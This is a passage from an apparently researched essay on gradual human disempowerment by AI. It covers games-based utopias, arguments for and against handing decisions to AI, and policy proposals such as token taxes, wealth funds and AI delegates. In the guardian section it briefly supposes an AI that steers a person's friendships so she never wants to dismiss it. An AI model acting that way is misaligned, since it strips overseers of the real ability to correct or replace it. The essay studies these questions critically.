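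The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life involves producing something of value, which deep redundancy would rule out. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. Hammerton complains that Bostrom doesn't defend this idea against rival theories or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. The complaint is fair, but most of us can postpone the problem, because an economy could stop needing people's work long before deep redundancy let anyone, for example, learn French without studying.

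### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but she uses a club because there would be no game without the difficulty.

Suits imagined a utopia where machines supply whatever people want as soon as they think of it. One inhabitant, John Striver, wants to build houses, although he could have a finished one immediately. Another, William Seeker, wants to do science, although the computers already hold all the answers. Both can do what they want, but carpentry and science have become games. Suits argued that only games would be left to do, and that they might be what makes life worth living.

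The philosopher John Danaher built on this idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He welcomes the end of jobs, but he worries that automation would cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher prefers a "virtual utopia" in which they devote themselves to games and similar pursuits, inside computer simulations or outside them. The players know they are playing, and their skills and friendships are real. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", by contrast, would make its users believe they were, say, writing a great novel.

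Games also need players who refuse to let a machine win for them. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) describes a friend who prompted Claude to improve a software-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, an attempt to finish the video game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game before, and had a world record within a couple of days. He reached the goal but skipped most of what Suits would have counted as playing.

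Games can't provide achievements that other people need. A player who wipes out a virtual disease may show as much skill and courage as the people who eradicated smallpox, but she doesn't save any lives. Suits himself had doubts about a life of games. At the end of his book, the people in his utopia can't bear the thought that their lives are only games. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, and eventually ban the computers.

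We should not exaggerate the loss. Biology would have had the theory of natural selection without Darwin, because Alfred Russel Wallace discovered it independently, and few people think less of Darwin for that. But someone still had to discover it, whereas in Suits's utopia nobody needs to discover anything.

### Would it be a mistake to stay in charge?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". He says humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and AI could be better in every respect. By aligned he means AI that is truthful and better motivated than we are, which is a higher standard than doing what its developers intend. He also thinks handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, presumably because they would be more likely to get the results they want.

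Suppose human leaders run a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, and AI systems would run a risk of 0.1%. Over a century, the chance of a nuclear war is 63% if people keep making the decisions and about 10% if they hand them over to AI. Anyone who insisted on human control would have to explain why keeping it was worth so many lives.

Davidson compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison fits the gap in competence but leaves out that ten-year-olds grow up and take over from their parents. People might never catch up with AI, in which case a guardianship meant to last until they did would never end.

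By late 2026 this had become a public argument about "handoverism". The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied it was fully aligned. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but thinks the other plans are either worse or too unstable to last, unless people don't build superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, the important decision is whether to build it, and people will have to decide before they know how far they can trust it.

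### Why govern ourselves if AI would do it better?

Teslo's objection applies even if the AI would choose well. She asks what democracy would mean if people were "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed, and when most of humanity would have consented to this. A referendum could answer part of her question, but the voters would also be deciding for their grandchildren, who might be unable to reverse the result.

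In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a similar ruler, a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people. Mill expected the people's mental abilities to decline, because few people take the trouble to think about public questions when their thoughts can have no effect. An AI could organise debates to keep its citizens thinking, but they would know that the debates had no effect on decisions.

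Mill cared mostly about what self-government does for people's characters, but others have wanted it for its own sake. Before Ghana became independent, Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquility". But colonial rulers also exploited and humiliated the people they governed, so we don't know whether Ghanaians would still have preferred self-government to a ruler who always treated them well.

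If citizens lost their votes, the government would no longer have to answer to them. That would be a loss even if, as a sceptic might add, each citizen has hardly any control to begin with. One vote among thirty million almost never decides an election, and someone who lost hers would probably notice no change in her life.

A benevolent AI might also stop being benevolent. An update could change its goals, or somebody could steal control of it. Even if the risk were only 0.1% a year, it would be about 63% over a thousand years. Human governments become harmful far more often than that, but people have usually replaced them eventually.

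In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe much as Bostrom does, and takes humanity's potential to be all the futures still open to it. A contented world may have closed off much better futures. If an incorruptible guardian had taken permanent charge of Europe in 1700 and followed the values of the time, it might have preserved slavery for ever, while most of those it consulted thought it was doing well. The best reply to this worry is that a wiser AI might have recognised that slavery was wrong before people did. But people in 1700 would have had trouble telling whether the AI they had built was wise or merely obedient.

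### Religious responses

Many Christians imagine heaven as roughly a life without necessary work, so they can hardly object to such a life in itself. In Genesis, Adam tends the garden of Eden, and hard toil comes later as a punishment. But Pope John Paul II taught in his 1981 encyclical *Laborem exercens* that people become more fully human by working. If he was right, people who lost their work to AI would lose something valuable even if their income continued.

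Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, in May 2026. He drew on it that October in an address to a meeting on AI at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He argued that machines are tools and not persons, and that they have no experiences, have no body, and don't know from the inside what love, work or responsibility means. He concluded that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must therefore stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. He also said that AI's future depends on human choices, and that people have a duty to refuse some uses of it.

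Neither Leo nor Davidson would favor a powerful system that nobody can predict, because Leo prefers a reliable one and Davidson wants strong evidence of alignment first. They would probably disagree about an AI judge that convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do. Leo warns that treating AI systems as legal persons could leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. An innocent defendant might still prefer the more accurate judge. But if it wrongly convicted her, she would want a person who could admit the mistake and had the authority to release her.

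Many religious believers want to give their lives over to an all-powerful God, whom they trust because they believe he is perfectly good and cannot change. They may not welcome a benevolent AI in the same way, because the engineers who build it make mistakes.

### Should AI succeed humanity?

Some people think AI should eventually take humanity's place. Teslo quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step", and a remark by Elon Musk, who called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) The roboticist Hans Moravec used a gentler comparison in *Mind Children* (1988), likening intelligent machines to children who go off to seek their fortunes while their aged parents fade away.

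The best argument for this view is that a mind's species doesn't matter in itself. Preferring humans just because they are human would be like preferring people of one's own race. If human lives are valuable because people are conscious, love one another and understand the world, then AI minds that did all this more fully would have lives at least as valuable as ours. They could also live in places where humans can't survive.

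Even if all this is true, it supports creating such minds, not replacing people with them. Parents can be delighted that their daughter is cleverer than they are without concluding that she should replace them. The argument also assumes that AI systems have experiences, and nobody has a reliable way to find out whether they do. If they don't, replacing people with them would produce what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland with no children", an advanced society with nobody there to benefit from it.

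### A guardian who always chooses well

Imagine a woman called Clara whose guardian chooses her home, her medical treatment and her friends. The guardian always chooses well, and Clara is content, but she has no way to dismiss it. Now suppose she has the right to dismiss the guardian whenever she likes but never uses it, and her life goes exactly as before.

Many people would say that Clara is better off with the right, although her days are the same either way. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains why. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter needs another explanation. Perhaps we doubt that the guardian will always choose well, as would be sensible with any real guardian, and want Clara to have a way out.

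Even if Clara had the right to dismiss the guardian, nobody would need her work, and she would have to find her purpose in games, friends or appreciating beauty. This objection is to redundancy itself, so no political arrangement can answer it. How serious it is depends on how much people need to be needed, and the retired Germans suggest that many could adapt.

The objection about self-government becomes much weaker. Clara now resembles someone who hires a financial adviser and follows all the advice, which most of us wouldn't call servitude. Mill's worry remains, because Clara still has little reason to think for herself. After twenty years she might no longer be able to judge whether the guardian was doing a good job.

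Clara's security depends on whether she could actually use her right to dismiss the guardian. She would need honest information from someone other than the guardian, and a way to live after dismissing it. The guardian would also have to leave her free to want to dismiss it. If it chose all her friends, it could discourage her from wanting this by choosing people who adored it.

People would have to exercise a right to dismiss the AI collectively, so a frightened majority might dismiss a good AI just before an epidemic. This risk is the main reason someone who accepted Davidson's argument might want to make a handover permanent. A great many people could die because of the mistake, but the survivors could put the AI back in charge. If people had given up the right to dismiss the AI and it turned out to be bad, they would have no way to correct their mistake.

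## What could keep people influential?

A right to dismiss a bad AI guardian is useful only if people still have enough influence to exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment. They and others have proposed partial measures, including new taxes, public ownership and AI systems that represent individual citizens.

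A measure meant to keep people influential can fail in several ways. It might protect people's incomes without giving them any more power. It might work only until a rival country or company did without it. Or it might leave people dependent on something just as fragile. Evidence is also scarce, because nobody has tried any of these measures in an economy that doesn't need workers.

### Taxing AI by the token

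Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, so a government could add a tax to the bill. The tax would be meant to replace revenue lost as jobs disappear. About three-quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxing labour, according to Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026).

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the price of AI tokens, so a 10% rate would raise ten cents on each dollar's worth sold. Only large AI companies would owe the tax, and only on sales to final consumers. The cloud company whose computers run the model would count the tokens and report the amount due. Exempting sales to other businesses avoids discouraging investment, but a firm that replaced its accountants with AI might then pay no token tax.

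An AI company could cheat by under-reporting its tokens, because the same sentence can be split into tokens in different ways and many models produce hidden reasoning that auditors can't see. Auditors would first compare the company's figures with independent records. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price instead of the price a company reports. As a last resort, they would inspect how the model generates its text. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, so for now auditors would need to use the third, which is intrusive. A firm could also run a freely available model on its own computers, where no cloud company would count its tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips to find such firms, but regard this as an open problem.

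A bill introduced in Congress in August 2026 would close some of these gaps. Large AI companies would pay tax on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever tax was higher, so they would gain little by redefining a token. A firm that used a downloadable model to cut its workforce costs would owe the tax itself, according to a press release from Representative Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue and rise with unemployment, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million, which would help pay for jobs in areas such as home building and child care.

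AI profits are harder to tax in countries that import their AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country whose AI profits leave as licence fees to a foreign owner. In the model, a token tax largely misses those profits, but a tax on the foreign company's local sales reaches them. Irwin and colleagues also want to charge their tax where the customer is, which should help. But they concede that the United States might retaliate, as it threatened to with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. They suggest that countries act together, as the European Union did when it passed its privacy law despite American opposition.

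Taxes have a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them with a simple majority, as Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. But two Brookings Institution researchers quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* expect a tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope" and would rather tax capital in general. Either tax could keep a government solvent after wages disappeared, but it would not give citizens any new power over that government.

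### Shares or cheques?

A government could use the money to pay everyone a regular income, or to buy shares in the companies that profit from AI. The economist Alex Imas told Patel that he worries about the first option, because if people depend on a cheque, "it really matters who's in power". Shares are property, which governments usually find harder to take away. But somebody has to choose which shares to buy, and this year's leading AI company might be worthless in ten years.

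Alaska's oil fund invests in companies around the world and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when low oil prices had left the state short of money, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the payment each year. A new governor won office in 2018 by promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had lost, but legislators refused, partly because this would have meant deep cuts to public services. The fund's principal was safer than the dividend because the state constitution forbids politicians to spend the principal.

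Norway's fund pays no dividend, but it owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at thousands of company meetings a year. Norwegians therefore have some influence over companies as well as an income from them, although officials cast the votes. Giving shares to individuals would avoid relying on officials, but individuals can sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state firms in 1992. Many quickly sold their vouchers for cash, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry.

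Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American fund would start with a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. It would pay Americans directly or, in the bill's words as quoted by Leddy, "in such manner as Congress may provide". That wording would leave Americans about as exposed as Alaskans were in 2016. Taking half of a company might also lead future AI companies to start in other countries. In the same interview with Patel, the economist Philip Trammell suggested that governments should instead raise money through a broad tax and buy the shares. A fund that bought shares worldwide would not put its own country's firms at a special disadvantage, so it should survive competition fairly well.

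A public fund that owns shares in companies is better than government cheques alone, because it gives people a claim on the companies, so they don't depend only on the government's goodwill. But the state still holds the shares, so people would need to keep control of the state.

### When a signature becomes a formality

A law could require human approval for important decisions, such as refusing someone a pension or launching an attack. Kulveit and colleagues propose such rules, among other measures, so that people keep the authority to decide even if AI systems take over the work.

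Suppose an official has to review 240 AI recommendations about disability benefits in an eight-hour day. She has two minutes for each, while the AI has read the whole medical file. If she wrongly overrules it, she will have to explain why to her manager, but if she wrongly agrees with it, she can say that she followed the system. Even a conscientious official might soon approve nearly everything. In 2022 Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. Sahoo imagines the same happening to a parliament, which still votes but only ratifies what AI recommends.

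Human approval can be more than a formality. Jurors in a criminal trial hear evidence from both sides, can take days to discuss it, and face no punishment if they acquit. A country couldn't give every pension decision this much attention, but it could do so for a few decisions. It may be best to choose those that give AI systems more power, because they are the hardest to reverse.

Competition would also make these rules harder to keep. Trammell told Patel that he expects human-only political roles to be transitional, because more efficient political systems run by AI will probably outcompete the others. That seems more likely for decisions where speed matters. A country could lose a war if it takes six minutes longer than its enemy to respond to a missile, but it loses little by taking six months to amend its constitution.

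### Laws that people can follow

The benefits official could do her job better if she understood the AI's reasons. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be easy to understand, so that people can still find their way through law, public administration and science without help. For example, a parliament could refuse to pass a tax law until a panel of ordinary accountants, working without AI, had applied it correctly to sample cases. STOC's rule that a human author must explain each paper applies the same idea to research on a small scale.

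Since the 1970s, a weaker rule has required American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. In 2022 the regulator confirmed that this applies even when they use a complicated algorithm. But a reason can be easy to understand without being the real one. An applicant who is told her debts were too high still doesn't know whether the algorithm would have accepted her with lower ones. The panel of accountants is a better test because it checks whether people can use the law, not whether they feel they understand it.

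Such rules would require a country to reject an AI-designed tax code that nobody could understand, even if it raised the same money and did less harm. A state can accept this loss at home, where no other government competes with it to write the tax code. A trading firm would find it much harder to give up profitable strategies just because no person understands them, unless its rivals had to do the same.

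### Practising without AI

A law stays understandable only while some people are trained to understand it. Trammell and Patel compare keeping up this training to exercise. Physical work once kept people fit, and obesity rose as that work disappeared. The sensible response was to exercise at the gym rather than return to farm work.

Some organisations already have people practise skills that machines usually handle. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015 because an enemy might disable GPS. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. These programmes prepare people for emergencies, but there is no evidence yet that they protect anyone's political influence. They may survive competition better than most measures, at least in armed forces, because a navy that can't navigate without satellites is more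 vulnerable to attack. A company would probably skip such practice unless a rule required it of competitors too.

Practice could also matter for power. Trammell and Patel argue that people can have real power by being necessary for production or by being able to cause destruction. They hope people could keep just enough of the second kind to demand a say in how laws are written. One way to do this might be to have an AI system whose authority expired each year unless a randomly chosen assembly of citizens renewed it. That would be far safer than giving everyone the means to make a dangerous virus. The assembly's threat to refuse would be credible only if people could manage without the system for a while, and practice would help them do that.

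### AI that speaks for you

People could also send AI systems to represent them. Kulveit and colleagues propose delegates that faithfully argue for a person's interests and are fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. This is their only proposal meant to help people win the competition with AI rather than restrain it.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the group's decision. In the experiment, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities by joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI that decided alone.

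Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having an agent better than relying on the single AI. Having an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between relying on the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. People also changed their minds more when they took part themselves, which suggests that they learn less from an argument when they delegate it.

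The other participants in these discussions were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment doesn't show how well delegates would settle a real conflict. In an earlier trial, where agents wrote policies instead of dividing a budget, they agreed at the first opportunity every time, which rarely happens in real politics.

Anthis and colleagues also ran nearly 6,000 simulated discussions to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by comparing each simulated person's preferred budget with the final one. Agents got closer to what their person wanted if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or asked for exact amounts. Of the five underlying models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

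In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't realise they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. People normally dismiss a bad agent, but they can't do that if they don't notice it is doing badly.

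AI delegates could make the rich more powerful, much as expensive lawyers do, because the rich could buy better ones. A government could prevent this by giving everyone the same model, but whoever controlled that model would then have some control over how every citizen was represented. Governments could also ignore what the delegates said.

### Aligning whole systems

Even if every delegate did exactly what its owner wanted, the overall result could be one nobody wanted. Navigation apps already cause a mild version of this problem. Each app finds its driver the fastest route, and together they fill quiet streets with traffic. In 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour because of this traffic.

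Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and influence in systems made up of many people, institutions and AI systems. They suggest it could draw on ecology, economics and the study of complex systems. For Leonia, this might mean finding rules for the apps that suited both drivers and residents, rather than improving any one app.

The field has produced more frameworks than results. In 2025, Joe Edelman and co-authors proposed "full-stack alignment", or aligning AI systems and the institutions around them together. They argued that this needs a richer account of what people value than a list of preferences. There are also simulations, such as Sahoo's. Srinivasan and colleagues found that putting one agent in charge of safety makes a team of AI agents more careful. That finding is useful, but a team of nine agents is very different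 from a country. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the field lacks a convincing picture of what success would look like.

### The cost of going first

Limiting AI could mean giving up a great deal. If AI could find a treatment for a common cancer five years sooner, a rule that delayed the treatment by those five years would lead to many deaths. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the restrictions they propose would often mean giving up something valuable, and that people would try harder to get around the rules the more they had to give up. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps.

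A country that acted alone would also fall behind. Suppose two countries have equally large economies. One limits AI and grows by 8% a year, while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years, the second economy is 44% larger. If AI raises those rates to 20% and 30%, the second economy is about five times as large. The most powerful countries might then be those whose people have the least influence, and a country that limited AI to protect its people's influence might have little influence over other countries.

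This objection applies much more to proposals that heavily restrict AI, such as a ban on letting it make business decisions, than to a wealth fund or a yearly drill, which restrict it little.

The usual reply is that not everyone has to agree. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an agreement among them and the governments that can regulate them might be enough. Each could accept limits it would refuse alone, because its main rivals would accept them too. Trammell and Patel add a tenuous hope that AI could help by detecting cheating quickly and making promises easier to keep.

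A small group of countries might be enough to slow the development of new models, but probably not to tax capital, because robot factories that don't need workers could move almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's investment might outgrow the rest combined and become too powerful to punish. An agreement to tax capital would therefore have to include any country that could become such a haven, or control the chips it would need.

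If a handful of presidents and chief executives agreed on how the whole world could use AI, everyone else would also have to trust them not to use that position for their own benefit. Publishing the agreement's terms would reduce this danger, as would inspectors who answered to people outside the agreement as well as to its members.

### Is there a plan yet?

Nobody appears to have published a complete plan since Kulveit and colleagues wrote that none existed. The proposals have become more detailed, and a few have reached Congress or had a first experiment, but each covers only part of the problem. 80,000 Hours says the best measures are unclear. In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz wrote that even within the armed forces, researchers still need a clear definition of gradual disempowerment before they can work out how to prevent it.
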